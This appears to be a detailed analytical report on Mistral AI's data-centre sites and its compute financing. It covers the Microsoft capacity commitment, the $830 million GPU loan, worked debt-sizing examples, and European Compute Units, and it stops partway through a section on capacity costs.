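Mistral has announced three sites for its own capacity: Bruyères-le-Châtel and Les Ulis, both south of Paris, and Borlänge. At each site, another company provides the building and Mistral installs computing equipment. Mistral also owns a share of Campus IA, a much larger project at Fouju, south-east of Paris.

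### Bruyères-le-Châtel

Eclairion, a French company that houses computing equipment in modular units, owns and runs Mistral's first site, which is also the only large Mistral site in operation. In February 2025, Mistral agreed to lease space there.

Under the original plan, Eclairion and Fluidstack, a GPU cloud company founded in London, would deliver a 40 MW cluster of 18,000 GPUs during 2025 (insideHPC, *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France*, 2025). Mistral hoped to open it that summer. According to the timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, the first GB200 racks arrived in July 2025, began production work in February 2026 and started serving outside customers in March. The site therefore opened about half a year late.

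In March 2026 Mistral also borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 of the newer GB300 GPUs for Bruyères. These seem to be in addition to the 18,000 GB200s, since Mistral lists both types in its fleet and NVIDIA wrote around June that the 18,000 GB200s were already operational. BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026), a reprint of a DatacenterDynamics article, suggested that Mistral had chosen the GB300s instead. NVIDIA didn't say where the GB200s were, but they are probably at Bruyères, because VentureBeat (2026) reported that the 40 MW facility there had been training models since early 2026.

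The site's power capacity is less clear. The Next Web's *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* (2026) lists a 44 MW facility and a 40 MW cluster as if they were separate, which would make 84 MW. But Eclairion's whole site offers up to 60 MW, according to DatacenterDynamics. Laurent (2026) wrote in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA* that the GB300s would bring the site's total to 44 MW of IT power, meaning power for the computers, excluding cooling.

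At Mensch's figure of 2 kW per GPU, 18,000 GB200s and 13,800 GB300s would need about 64 MW, which is more than the 44 MW. Some of the GB200s may be elsewhere, or the 44 MW may cover only part of the equipment. Mistral didn't explain how much of the 44 MW the new chips would use. The safest assumption is that the total is 44 MW and the number of GPUs is uncertain.

The opening dates are easier to reconcile, because they refer to different hardware. The GB200s went into production in February 2026. The 13,800 GB300s were due by the end of June, and Linklaters, the law firm that advised the lenders, also gave the second quarter as the date. Mistral received its first GB300s in December 2025, so at least some are probably running, but it doesn't seem to have announced that all of them are.

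### Did Mistral take over a project from Fluidstack?

On 18 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Fluidstack had left two French projects to concentrate on the United States. One was a planned 1 GW data centre at Bosquel in northern France. The other was a project south of Paris with Mistral and Eclairion, which matches the 2025 plan for Bruyères. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report.

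Mistral was already the customer at Bruyères, so it didn't acquire someone else's data centre. The buyer and operator of the equipment seem to have changed. Twelve days after the Bloomberg report, Mistral announced that it had borrowed money to buy GPUs for the site. Its first GB300s had arrived three months earlier, so it had probably been moving towards this for some time. Neither company has published the terms of a handover.

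Mistral did not take over Bosquel. The authorities reopened that site to other bidders and had not picked one when the report appeared.

### Could Microsoft use Bruyères?

Bruyères fits the timing better than any other site because it is already running. It is also in France. The hardware fits less well, because *The frontier AI cloud* doesn't list any Vera Rubin GPUs in Mistral's current fleet.

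This doesn't rule the site out, since Microsoft could be renting some of Mistral's older GPUs as well as the new ones. If Azure customers are to get access "soon", as SiliconANGLE put it, the older GPUs are the obvious place to start.

The bigger problem is limited space, because Mistral trains its own models at Bruyères and rents capacity there to other customers. Nvidia is apparently one of them, since Gide, Mistral's law firm on the loan, wrote that the capacity "will notably be made available to Nvidia". If the site can grow from 44 MW to 60 MW and Eclairion has no other tenants, the extra 16 MW would hold between 3,700 and 6,400 Rubin GPUs, at the 2.5 to 4.3 kW per GPU given in the previous section. That would be useful to Microsoft but wouldn't be enough for a multibillion-dollar contract at likely prices.

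### Les Ulis

In the last week of May 2026, Mistral announced a 10 MW inference data centre at Les Ulis, and the American data centre company Digital Realty (2026) announced that it would host a 10 MW Mistral cluster at its "Paris South campus". These are the same site, so its 10 MW should be counted only once in Mistral's total capacity. Structure Research's *Mistral AI deploys with Digital Realty in Paris, France* (2026) places the Digital Realty deployment in Les Ulis and also gives its purpose as inference.

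The site was due to open in the third quarter of 2026. W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) specifies "full operation" by then, and VentureBeat gives the same quarter. Techzine wrote that the site would open "next year", meaning 2027, but this is probably a mistake, since it was summarising VentureBeat's article. The quarter ended in September, and neither Mistral nor Digital Realty appears to have confirmed the opening.

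Mistral hasn't disclosed which GPUs it is using at Les Ulis. Its fleet includes the B300, a Blackwell GPU that also comes in smaller servers, and some B300s could be at the site. Even if Mistral filled the site with Vera Rubin systems, 10 MW would power only 2,300 to 4,000 GPUs. At $4.92 per GPU-hour, renting all of them for five years would cost $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion.

Les Ulis can't account for most of the deal, and Mistral needs it to run models for its own customers. Mistral may have room to expand there. The first building on the campus has 12 data halls and its own high-voltage substation, and Digital Realty plans a second with 20, according to Baxtel. Mistral hasn't said it will take more of the campus.

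### Borlänge

Borlänge is the only site where the hardware clearly matches. In February 2026, Mistral and the Swedish company EcoDataCenter announced a €1.2 billion investment there. Their announcement, as published by Datacenter Forum, says the data centre will host Vera Rubin GPUs. EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate the site, and Mistral will lease capacity in it.

The campus is on the grounds of a former paper mill, Kvarnsveden. Rowley reported in *EcoDataCenter breaks ground on mega campus in Borlänge* that the whole campus will have access to 250 MW at launch and could grow to 600 MW. Mistral's part is much smaller. According to Baxtel, the first two buildings have 24 MW of IT power, of which Mistral has leased 23 MW.

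The price supports the smaller figure of 23 MW. At Mensch's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, 23 MW would cost about $1.15 billion over five years. Mistral and EcoDataCenter's €1.2 billion was worth about $1.42 billion at the time, enough for 28 MW at that rate but far too little for 250 MW.

Mistral's 23 MW at Borlänge would hold between 5,300 and 9,200 Rubin GPUs. That fits the "thousands" in the release but is harder to reconcile with "multibillion". At $4.92 an hour, renting every one of those GPUs for five years would cost $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion, so Microsoft could take the entire site and still barely reach "multibillion". At $8 an hour, the range is $1.9 billion to $3.2 billion, which would be enough only if Microsoft took all or nearly all of the site.

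The published dates are consistent. EcoDataCenter began construction in September 2025 and expected to complete the first data centre in early 2027 (EcoDataCenter, 2025). BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026) says that the first facilities will open in 2027, and VentureBeat reports that development will continue through 2027.

Once a building is finished, Mistral still needs time to get a cluster running in it. Its first GB200 racks took about seven months to go from arrival to production. With the same delay, racks that reached Borlänge in early 2027 would enter production that autumn. Mistral was also building its software during those seven months, so it should be faster this time.

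EcoDataCenter plans a third building for the first quarter of 2028 and has awarded an installation contract worth 650 million Swedish kronor. Baxtel doesn't name a tenant for it. If Mistral leased that building too, Borlänge could hold a much larger share of Microsoft's capacity, but most of Microsoft's use would then begin in 2028 or later.

### Campus IA

Campus IA is large enough for any plausible version of the deal, but Mistral owns it jointly with Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and MGX, a technology investment company from the United Arab Emirates. The four shareholders haven't published how much of the capacity, if any, each may use.

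RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, signed a connection contract with the project in January (RTE, 2026). RTE is to supply 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029, and the equipment could eventually support 1,400 MW. The contract was the first under a fast-track procedure that France created for a few sites suited to very large users of electricity.

The first 240 MW could power between 56,000 and 96,000 Rubin GPUs, more than the highest estimate in the previous section. The grid connection is planned for the end of 2027, and The Next Web gives 2028 as a possible start for the campus itself. No one seems to have reported a construction milestone since the grid contract, and the partners haven't announced which GPUs they will install.

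Microsoft could become a direct customer of Campus IA, whose chief executive, Thibaud Desfossés, said the campus is meant to serve the big cloud and AI companies. That would be a separate deal from the July commitment. For Fouju to be part of that commitment, Mistral would presumably have to take space there, install GPUs and rent them to Microsoft, much as it could at Borlänge.

It is also unclear whether any of the campus counts towards Mistral's target of 1 GW by 2030. Adding all 700 MW to Mistral's total would be a mistake.

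### Which site fits best?

Mistral's three announced sites total about 77 MW: 44 at Bruyères, 10 at Les Ulis and 23 at Borlänge. That leaves 123 MW, more than half of its 200 MW target for 2027, without a publicly identified site.

Microsoft's capacity could easily be in that missing part. Mistral told AFP that the deal would speed up both the financing and the "development" of Mistral Compute, so some of the money may be for sites that were not yet under way. A new lease in France would also fit Dastin's report better than Borlänge does.

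The table ranks the sites by how likely each is to hold the largest part of Microsoft's capacity. The ranking is inferred from hardware, space and dates, and neither Microsoft nor Mistral has confirmed any of it.

| Rank | Site | Power | GPUs | Opening | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Borlänge | 23 MW leased | Vera Rubin | 2027 | In Sweden, and small for the price |
| 2 | A site Mistral hasn't announced | Up to 123 MW, if Mistral meets its target | Unknown | By the end of 2027 on the same assumption | No direct evidence that it exists |
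| 3 | Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW, perhaps up to 60 MW | GB200 and GB300 | In production since February 2026 | Older GPUs, and other users |
| 4 | Campus IA | 240 MW by the end of 2027 | Not disclosed | Possibly 2028 | Mistral is one of four shareholders |
| 5 | Les Ulis | 10 MW | Not disclosed | Planned for the third quarter of 2026 | Too small, and Mistral needs it for inference |

The first two candidates are close in likelihood. Borlänge ranks higher mainly because it is already under construction and has a lease and the right GPUs. If Dastin's report means that all of Microsoft's capacity will be in France, Borlänge is ruled out and a new French site becomes the best guess.

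The ranking would also be different for the first GPUs that Microsoft uses. Bruyères would lead, since it was the only Mistral site that AFP described as operational when the companies announced the deal. Microsoft seems more likely to use a combination of sites than any single one, starting with some Blackwell capacity near Paris, then Vera Rubin at Borlänge, then whatever Mistral builds or leases next.

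### What could delay delivery?

The Next Web pointed out that almost all the capacity Mistral is promising for 2030 still has to be built. It also listed the usual obstacles for European data centres, including scarce grid connections, slow planning decisions, rising building costs and a shortage of skilled workers.

The grid is the main risk at Fouju. Campus IA can't run many GPUs until RTE delivers the first 240 MW, due at the end of 2027, and a six-month slip would delay most of what depends on it by the same amount. Borlänge needs less power at first, but the local grid company still has to complete two substations next to the server halls. The missing 123 MW is most at risk, because a site without a grid connection would have to get one and be running within about a year. Mistral could avoid the wait by leasing space in a data centre that already has power, as it did at Les Ulis.

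Construction and installation can also take longer than planned. Bruyères opened about half a year late even though Eclairion's site already existed, and one of the original partners has since reportedly left the project. Borlänge is a new building in a country where Mistral hasn't run a data centre before, but its landlord, EcoDataCenter, already operates a campus about nine miles away at Falun.

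Then Mistral has to get the chips. Its chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, said in May that computing was becoming "supply constrained", and Mistral is competing for Vera Rubin chips with far larger customers, including Microsoft itself. Foxconn will build and first test some of the Vera Rubin racks in the Czech Republic, and the French company Bull will assemble and validate them in Angers. *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs qui feront tourner l’IA de demain* (Leroy, 2026) reports that Bull is spending €80 million to modernise the Angers factory. European assembly may shorten the last steps of delivery, but it doesn't increase the supply of GPUs, and Mistral hasn't said it will buy from Bull.

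Mistral has an unusually close relationship with its GPU supplier, Nvidia, which is an investor in Mistral, a fellow shareholder in Campus IA and apparently a customer at Bruyères. Nvidia therefore has several reasons to make sure Mistral gets its GPUs, although it hasn't publicly promised a delivery date.

A delay at one site could also affect customers at another. Five large European organisations, including ASML and the shipping group CMA CGM, have signed multi-year commitments for capacity that Mistral has mostly yet to build. If Mistral has only part of its 200 MW at the end of 2027, it will have to divide that capacity among these customers, Microsoft and its own researchers. The companies haven't disclosed who would have priority.

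## How does a customer's commitment help Mistral borrow?

Mistral told AFP that the Microsoft deal gives it "greater visibility" to speed up the financing of Mistral Compute. Visibility here means how well a company can predict its income. Lenders depend on that income for repayment, and they can rely more on a commitment from Microsoft than on a sales forecast from a three-year-old company.

Mistral could already borrow without Microsoft's commitment. Seven banks lent it $830 million for GPUs in March 2026, nearly four months before the deal. The commitment should help Mistral borrow more, or on better terms, but no lender seems to have said publicly that it is relying on the commitment.

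### Why lenders want a contract first

Mistral has to buy GPUs months before it can rent them out, and it then needs years of rental income to recover their cost. If too few customers sign up, chips sit idle and lose value while Mistral still owes interest to its banks and rent to its landlord.

A take-or-pay contract moves much of that risk to the customer. Instead of predicting demand for AI in 2029, the lender has to judge whether Microsoft will pay, which is very likely, and whether Mistral will deliver what it promised, which is less certain.

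Lenders like the biggest cloud companies because they have strong credit ratings, sign contracts that run well beyond the loan and have few rights to leave early, says Matt Dunn in *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing from Clifford Chance. Dunn is a partner at the law firm, which advises on such loans, and was talking mainly about companies that rent whole data centres. Lenders see GPU rental as riskier, because the businesses involved have less of a track record and the equipment might not work as planned.

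Some lenders in Western Europe do finance sites that have no customers yet, according to Dunn. They lend against land with permits and power, which is scarce and slow to obtain. Mistral would find it hard to borrow that way because, apart from its share of Campus IA, it leases space in other companies' buildings and owns mostly chips. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *KEEP THE “INFRA” IN AI INFRA* (2026) says that a site with scarce power can keep its value even when the hardware needs replacing. At Mistral's leased sites, much of that value belongs to the landlord, so Mistral probably needs a good customer contract more than a property developer would.

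### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, not estimates of the Microsoft deal. Suppose a GPU project earns $300 million a year and costs $60 million a year to run, leaving $240 million for debt payments. A bank will not let the borrower commit all of that, because one bad month would mean a missed payment. It requires income after running costs to be at least, say, 1.3 times the debt payments, so the borrower can pay at most $240 million ÷ 1.3, or about $185 million a year.

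The largest loan that those payments can support, with equal payments at the end of each year for five years and interest at 8%, is:

Loan = yearly payment × (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) ÷ 0.08

The part after the multiplication sign comes to about 3.99, so the project can borrow about $737 million.

If the project expected the same income but had no contracts, the bank might require that income to be 2.0 times the debt payments instead of 1.3. The yearly payment would fall to $120 million and the loan to about $479 million. That is $258 million less than the project could borrow with contracts, even though the GPUs, rents and running costs are the same.

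Mistral has to pay for whatever part of the hardware it can't borrow against. If the hardware cost $900 million, Mistral would need $163 million of its own money with the contract and $421 million without it. A company with $421 million could therefore build more than twice as much if it had contracts for all the capacity.

The higher ratio protects the bank if sales fall. At 1.3 times, revenue can fall by about 18% before the project can't cover its debt payments, compared with 40% at 2.0 times. An 18% margin is thin for a business that has to find new customers every few months, but it may be enough if Microsoft has promised to pay.

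A contract could also lower the interest rate, but this matters less. At 10% instead of 8%, the larger loan would still be about $700 million.

Real banks may be stricter or looser than this, and the ratios they would require of Mistral aren't public. Some would probably refuse to lend without a customer contract.

### The $830 million loan

Mistral announced the loan on 30 March 2026. The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026) calls it the company's first debt financing, which is true not counting the convertible bonds that Microsoft and others bought in 2024. The lenders were Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, MUFG and Natixis.

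The loan was for 13,800 GB300 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel, or about $60,000 of debt per GPU. Gide, Mistral's law firm, wrote that the loan would "contribute to" buying them, so Mistral probably put in some of its own money. Most of the debt, about $720 million, is in dollars, and the other €94 million is in euros. Mistral makes most of its sales in Europe, so a weaker euro would make the dollar debt harder to repay. Gide's team included specialists in hedging, which can reduce this risk. Payments from Microsoft would reduce it further if they are in dollars.

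Linklaters, which advised the banks, calls this the first limited-recourse financing of GPU infrastructure in Europe. Under a limited-recourse loan, the banks expect repayment mainly from the project's income and have only a limited claim on the rest of the company if the project fails, so customers' contracts matter more here than for an ordinary corporate loan.

The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* points out that Mistral avoided giving up shares by borrowing, but that the loan is risky for both the company and its banks because Mistral is unlikely to make a profit soon. The limited-recourse structure shifts some of that risk from Mistral to the banks, though Mistral could still lose the GPUs it trains its models on.

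The loan was large for the company. Its interest rate and length are unknown, as Laurent noted at the time. At the worked example's 8% over five years, Mistral would owe about $208 million a year, roughly half of the $400 million in annual recurring revenue it had reached in February, according to The Next Web. To earn 1.3 times its loan payments, which would give the banks a cushion, Mistral would need each of the 13,800 GPUs to bring in about $2.24 an hour after running costs, around the clock.

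### What secured it?

Neither law firm has published a list of the collateral. BeBeez reported that Eclairion owns the building, so Mistral can't have pledged it to the banks as security. Lenders on this kind of loan usually want rights over the equipment, the customer contracts and the bank account that receives the rent, and the seven banks probably have some rights over all three.

Lenders outside Europe had already made loans against GPUs. The 2023 Reuters story *CoreWeave raises $2.3 billion in debt collateralized by Nvidia chips* describes an American loan secured by H100s, which are two generations older than Vera Rubin.

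Nvidia is apparently a customer at Bruyères. If it signed a long contract for some of the GPUs, the banks had a wealthy customer to rely on, and the March loan worked in much the same way as a loan backed by Microsoft would. But Gide mentioned only Nvidia's use of the site, and didn't describe a contract or connect that use to the security for the loan.

Nvidia has played this role for other companies. It invested in Lambda, an AI cloud company that buys its chips, and then rented computing from it, according to the law firm Clifford Chance. The law firm also says that some chip manufacturers guarantee part of the rent that lenders are counting on. If Nvidia did something similar for Mistral, the March loan is weaker evidence that banks will finance Mistral's GPUs based on ordinary demand.

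Mistral is the other main user of Bruyères. Linklaters wrote that the GPUs would train Mistral's own models as well as those of its customers. Income from Mistral's own use ultimately depends on Mistral's finances, which a limited-recourse lender tries not to rely on, whereas Microsoft's rent would come from outside the company.

The loan didn't depend on any publicly announced commitment from Microsoft. In March, Mensch attributed the spending to "surging and sustained demand" from governments, companies and research institutions that would rather not depend on other firms' clouds, according to National Technology News' *Mistral raises $830m to build out Nvidia-powered data centres*.

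### Which terms matter most?

The real terms are private, so the table applies some possible terms to the invented project above, assuming the bank lends only against guaranteed income and requires that income to be 1.3 times the debt payments.

| Contract with the customer | Largest loan |
|---|---|
| Five years, $300 million a year guaranteed | $737 million |
| As above, but the customer pays a fifth of the total in advance | $553 million, plus $300 million from the customer |
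| As above, but with no advance and only 80% guaranteed | $553 million |
| Full guarantee, but payments start a year late and end on the original date | $566 million |
| Full guarantee, but for three years | $476 million |

Prepayment helps most. A fifth of a $1.5 billion contract is $300 million, and if the customer deducts that advance evenly from later bills, it pays $240 million a year. The lower income supports a smaller loan, but Mistral has $853 million to spend at the start, compared with $737 million without prepayment. The total is higher because the advance needs no safety margin and, in this example, carries no interest. Microsoft agreed to prepay a fifth of its contract with IREN, but may not have done so with Mistral.

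The amount Mistral can borrow depends on how much of Microsoft's commitment is binding. If 20% of the revenue is no longer guaranteed, the loan falls by 25%, because the project still costs $60 million a year to run. A bank would probably lend something against the revenue that isn't guaranteed, but less per dollar.

Even under a full take-or-pay contract, a customer can normally pay less when the service falls short, through discounts called service credits. Patrice Navarro, another partner at Clifford Chance, warns that these can "quietly erode" a commitment that looks solid on paper. Microsoft's excellent credit doesn't protect lenders if the GPUs are down and Microsoft doesn't owe the money. Lenders therefore track the service and set triggers that let them stop lending or demand early repayment if it gets worse.

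It would also help to know whether Microsoft has its own racks or draws on a common pool. A bank can fairly easily lend against the income from a particular set of racks. If Microsoft, Mistral's researchers and other customers share the machines, it is harder to tell which income backs which loan, and who loses capacity when some GPUs fail.

The **start date** matters because interest builds up while the project earns nothing. In the table, a later start cuts the loan to $566 million, partly because of that interest and partly because the customer pays for only four years. If the end date moved back too, the loan would fall only to about $682 million. Vera Rubin racks at Borlänge are unlikely to be in production before 2027, so a bank that lends against them today has to wait and accept the risk of further delay.

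**Termination rights** can reduce how much a bank will lend against a long contract. If Microsoft could leave after three years for any reason, a cautious bank would treat a five-year contract like the three-year one in the table. In this example, Mistral could then borrow about as much as it could with no contract. It could borrow somewhat more, about $646 million in total, if the bank also lent against uncontracted income in the last two years at the stricter ratio of 2.0.

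Banks can accept a contract that lets Microsoft leave in some circumstances. Microsoft would expect the right to leave if Mistral failed to deliver, as Nebius gave it that right. Lenders typically want notice before Microsoft leaves, time to fix the problem, and the right to bring in another operator if Mistral can't fix it. Microsoft would have to agree to these terms, usually in a separate agreement with the banks.

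The order of the negotiations could therefore matter. Simon Connor of Clifford Chance says that banks now often help shape customer contracts during negotiations, and the firm warns that it is much harder to make a contract suitable for lenders after it has been signed. If Mistral signed with Microsoft before lining up banks for its new sites, it might have to ask Microsoft for changes.

### GPUs lose value quickly

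A bank can seize the GPUs if the borrower stops paying, but by then they may be worth less than the debt. On the $737 million loan, the borrower still owes about $476 million after two years. If the hardware cost $900 million and loses 20% of its value each year, it is worth $576 million by then, and the bank could recover its money by selling it. If it loses 35% a year, it is worth only $380 million, almost $100 million less than the debt.

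CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told Reuters that for the $2.3 billion loan, the company and its lenders negotiated how fast the chips would depreciate compared with how fast CoreWeave would repay.

The evidence on how quickly GPUs depreciate is mixed. Mistral borrowed to buy GB300s in March 2026, and by the autumn Nvidia was shipping large numbers of Vera Rubin, which produces about twice as much output per megawatt at ordinary speeds. That is a strong reason to replace older chips at a site with a fixed amount of power. But Nvidia also reports rising rents for its older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, which suggests that old chips can hold their value well. Nvidia benefits from that belief, though, and GPUs are currently scarce. A bank lending today is exposed to GPU prices around 2030, when supply could be very different.

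Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner suggests asking whether a customer will still pay for the equipment when the first contract ends. Older GPUs can run finished models or do lighter training, but they are worth running only if the rent covers their electricity. If future demand is uncertain, a bank is safest if its loan is repaid before the first contract ends.

That limits how much Mistral can borrow against a five-year commitment. If the bank wanted repayment in four years, to keep one year of Microsoft's payments in reserve, the loan in the example would fall from $737 million to about $611 million. The best guess is that Microsoft signed for five years, in which case Mistral's lenders would probably want repayment in four or five.

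A longer commitment would help Mistral borrow, but less than its headline value implies. Over ten years Mistral would probably have to replace the GPUs at least once, and the bank would want to know how it would pay for the replacements.

### Has anyone lent against the deal?

No announced loan appears to be tied to the Microsoft commitment, though Mistral could have signed one without announcing it, and a small announcement this autumn could easily have been missed.

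The most likely candidate is a loan that was already under discussion. The European Investment Bank's *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026) describes a €3 billion project to build and run Mistral's GPU capacity in France and Sweden. The bank, the EU's public lender, is considering lending about €1 billion of that, more than the March loan. Its appraisal dates from 18 May, two months before Microsoft and Mistral announced their deal, so the project did not begin as a response to that deal.

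Still, the commitment could make this loan easier to approve. The bank gives three reasons why European companies invest too little in AI computing: high upfront costs, uncertain future demand and uncertainty about how long the equipment will stay useful. A firm commitment from Microsoft would remove much of the uncertainty about demand and, if it lasted long enough, some of the uncertainty about the equipment. It could also help Mistral raise the other €2 billion. But the bank wants to help European organisations keep control of their data and computing, so it might ask how much of the capacity would be left for them.

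The bank was still appraising the project when it published this description on 2 July. Its summary of that month's approvals, *EIB Group approves over €17 billion in new financing*, doesn't mention Mistral. DevelopmentAid's summary of a later round, *EIB approves over €9 billion in financing to boost European businesses*, doesn't either. Both summaries list only some of the approved projects, so they don't rule out approval.

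Mistral also raised €3 billion in September by selling shares, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI lève un montant record de 3 milliards d'euros* (2026), rather than by borrowing against this contract.

More lenders may soon be interested in financing AI projects. In August, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with six large investment firms and banks, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, aimed at raising more than $500 billion for AI computing. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner cautions that this won't make every GPU project a good credit risk, and there is no sign yet that Mistral will get any of the money.

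If Mistral announces a large loan in the coming months, it may be hard to tell how much of it was due to Microsoft. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that Mistral also has multi-year commitments from five European organisations, and a bank could lend against those contracts too. The best evidence of Microsoft's role would be a statement from the lender naming Microsoft's payments as a source of repayment, or a loan for the specific GPUs that Microsoft will use.

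## What else pays for Mistral's data centres, and is it enough?

Mistral has also sold shares, it earns revenue from existing customers, and five European organisations have committed to buying computing capacity that it hasn't built yet. Together with Microsoft's commitment and some more borrowing, these sources could plausibly pay for the 200 MW that Mistral wants by the end of 2027, but they are far from enough for 1 GW.

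These sources of money overlap. Microsoft and the five organisations will pay Mistral over several years, and their payments will count as revenue. Anyone who adds the commitments to a forecast of Mistral's revenue may include the same money twice.

### The September share sale

On 8 September 2026, Mistral announced it had raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) by selling new shares. Samsung Electronics led the round, with the private equity firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. The investors valued Mistral at more than €21 billion including the new money, so they received roughly 14% of the company. A year earlier, ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, had led a €1.7 billion round at a valuation of €11.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*.

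Nvidia, ASML, BNP Paribas and Bpifrance all bought more shares in Mistral, and the new investors included BlackRock funds and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* does not name Microsoft as a participant.

Mistral doesn't have to repay the €3 billion it raised and can spend it before a site earns anything, so the money can help cover the part of the hardware bill that lenders won't. But Mistral also plans to spend it on research, training its own models and expanding abroad. Deutscher (2026), in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*, mentions computing infrastructure only in connection with training. GPUs that Mistral uses for training earn no rent, so not all of the €3 billion is available for the capacity that Microsoft and others will use.

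### Revenue

The latest figure for Mistral's actual revenue comes from Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, which estimates that annual recurring revenue reached $400 million in January 2026, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Annual recurring revenue is usually a recent month's recurring sales multiplied by twelve, so the estimate implies sales of about $33 million a month.

In April, Mistral forecast that its monthly revenue would reach $80 million by the end of the year, as Deutscher notes. That is a rate of $960 million a year, close to the company's target of $1 billion. Mensch gave the French deputies a target of €1 billion, about $1.16 billion. In September, Mistral announced that it had more than 125 large corporate customers but gave no revenue figure, so it isn't clear whether the company is on track.

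Even if Mistral reaches $80 million a month in December, its 2026 revenue will be much less than $960 million. It would be about $680 million if sales rose steadily from January's level. Mistral also has to pay 1,000 staff and run its existing GPUs, so little of this is likely to be left for construction. Revenue will matter more for repaying loans once the data centres are open.

Mistral is also trying to charge more for guaranteed access to computing. Fame Systems' *Mistral Lays Groundwork for Data Sovereignty With Regional AI Inference* (2026) reports a 10% surcharge for customers who choose the region where their inference runs. Customers who pay 75% more than the standard price get agreed capacity and guaranteed 99.5% availability. That should raise the income from each GPU, although Mistral may have to keep some GPUs free to honour the guarantee.

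### How European Compute Units work

A single company rarely needs enough computing to justify a new data centre. Mistral (2026) announced European Compute Units, or ECUs, on 11 August as a way to combine the demand of several. The scheme works roughly like this:

1. A customer commits to spending money with Mistral over several years. Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, told European Business Magazine that the term is around five years with no early exit, according to The Next Web.
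2. Mistral uses the combined commitments to help finance new capacity, and to decide how much to build and where.
3. The customer receives ECUs, which give it access to that capacity over the years of the contract.
4. The customer chooses what to use them for. TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026) lists inference, training and adapting existing models.

For example, a company might commit €50 million over five years. It could use most of its ECUs for inference at first, then switch to training a model on its own data in the third year. It wouldn't need a new contract to switch, but it would have to keep paying even if it lost interest in AI.

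The first customers are ASML, the Spanish travel technology company Amadeus, the French IT services company Capgemini, the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts, and CMA CGM. TechCentral.ie also lists the software company Factory. This may be a misreading of Mistral's announcement, in which Factory's chief executive praises Mistral's hosting of open models but does not commit to buying capacity.

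VentureBeat's *Mistral AI wants to build 1 gigawatt of European compute by 2030* compares ECUs to power-purchase agreements, in which a company promises to buy electricity for years from, say, a wind farm that doesn't exist yet, and the developer borrows against the promise. The comparison works well for the financing but less well for what the buyer gets, because a megawatt-hour will be just as useful in 2031 as it is now, while an hour on a 2026 GPU will probably be worth much less by then.

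How Mistral defines a unit therefore matters a lot. If an ECU buys a fixed number of hours on a particular chip, the customer bears the loss as that chip ages. If it buys computing at the going price, the customer benefits when newer chips make computing cheaper. Mistral hasn't published the definition, or the contracts' capacity, prices and delivery dates.

The customers are taking a risk. As Fame Systems points out, they signed multi-year commitments to one provider before the capacity was fully settled. In return, they get a claim on scarce computing and some influence over what Mistral builds.

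The start date of the five years is also unknown. If the term began in August 2026, the first contracts will end in August 2031, less than a year after Mistral hopes to finish its first gigawatt. Lenders could rely on those contracts to finance the first 200 MW, but not much of what comes later. If the five years begin only when the capacity opens, the contracts could help finance later sites too.

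### How do ECUs compare with Microsoft's commitment?

Both are promises to pay for computing capacity that Mistral mostly hasn't built yet. Microsoft's is probably much larger, but that is a guess without figures for the ECUs.

| | ECUs | Microsoft's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Five European organisations so far | One American cloud company |
| Value | Not disclosed | "Multibillion dollar" |
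| Term | Around five years | Not disclosed, probably five years |
| Early exit | Reportedly none | Not disclosed |
| What the customer gets | Access to Mistral Compute's range of products | Use of part of Mistral's GPU infrastructure |
| Who uses it | Mainly the customers themselves | Microsoft and its Azure customers |

A lender might prefer Microsoft because it is creditworthy and can fill a whole site. But a data centre with one big tenant has a serious problem if that tenant doesn't renew. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung describes a similar choice for the large AI data centres that the European Commission wants to support. Those centres could rely on a few customers with very high demand or serve many smaller ones, and Mistral is trying to do both.

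Mistral probably counts Microsoft's capacity toward the same 200 MW and 1 GW targets. Microsoft doesn't seem to be an ECU customer, since Mistral listed the Microsoft partnership and the ECUs as separate steps in a post on 24 August. But Mistral has only one set of capacity targets, which it had before either announcement. Linklaters gave the 200 MW target when it described the March loan. Dastin mentioned the 1 GW target in his report on the Microsoft deal, and Mistral repeated it when it launched the ECUs.

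If so, the two groups of customers both add to Mistral's income but have to share the same data-centre capacity. Unless Mistral builds more, each GPU that Microsoft reserves leaves one fewer for ASML or CMA CGM.

### What would 200 MW and 1 GW cost?

In May, W.Media reported that Mistral had a €4 billion programme for computing infrastructure in France and Sweden. If that pays for 200 MW, the cost is €20 million per megawatt, and 1 GW would cost €20 billion at the same rate.

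However, it isn't clear that the programme covers the 200 MW. W.Media wrote that the programme includes expansion towards both 200 MW by 2027 and 1 GW by 2030. The €4 billion can't cover the full gigawatt, because that would leave €4 million per megawatt, and a megawatt can power at least three Vera Rubin racks, which cost up to $8.8 million each.

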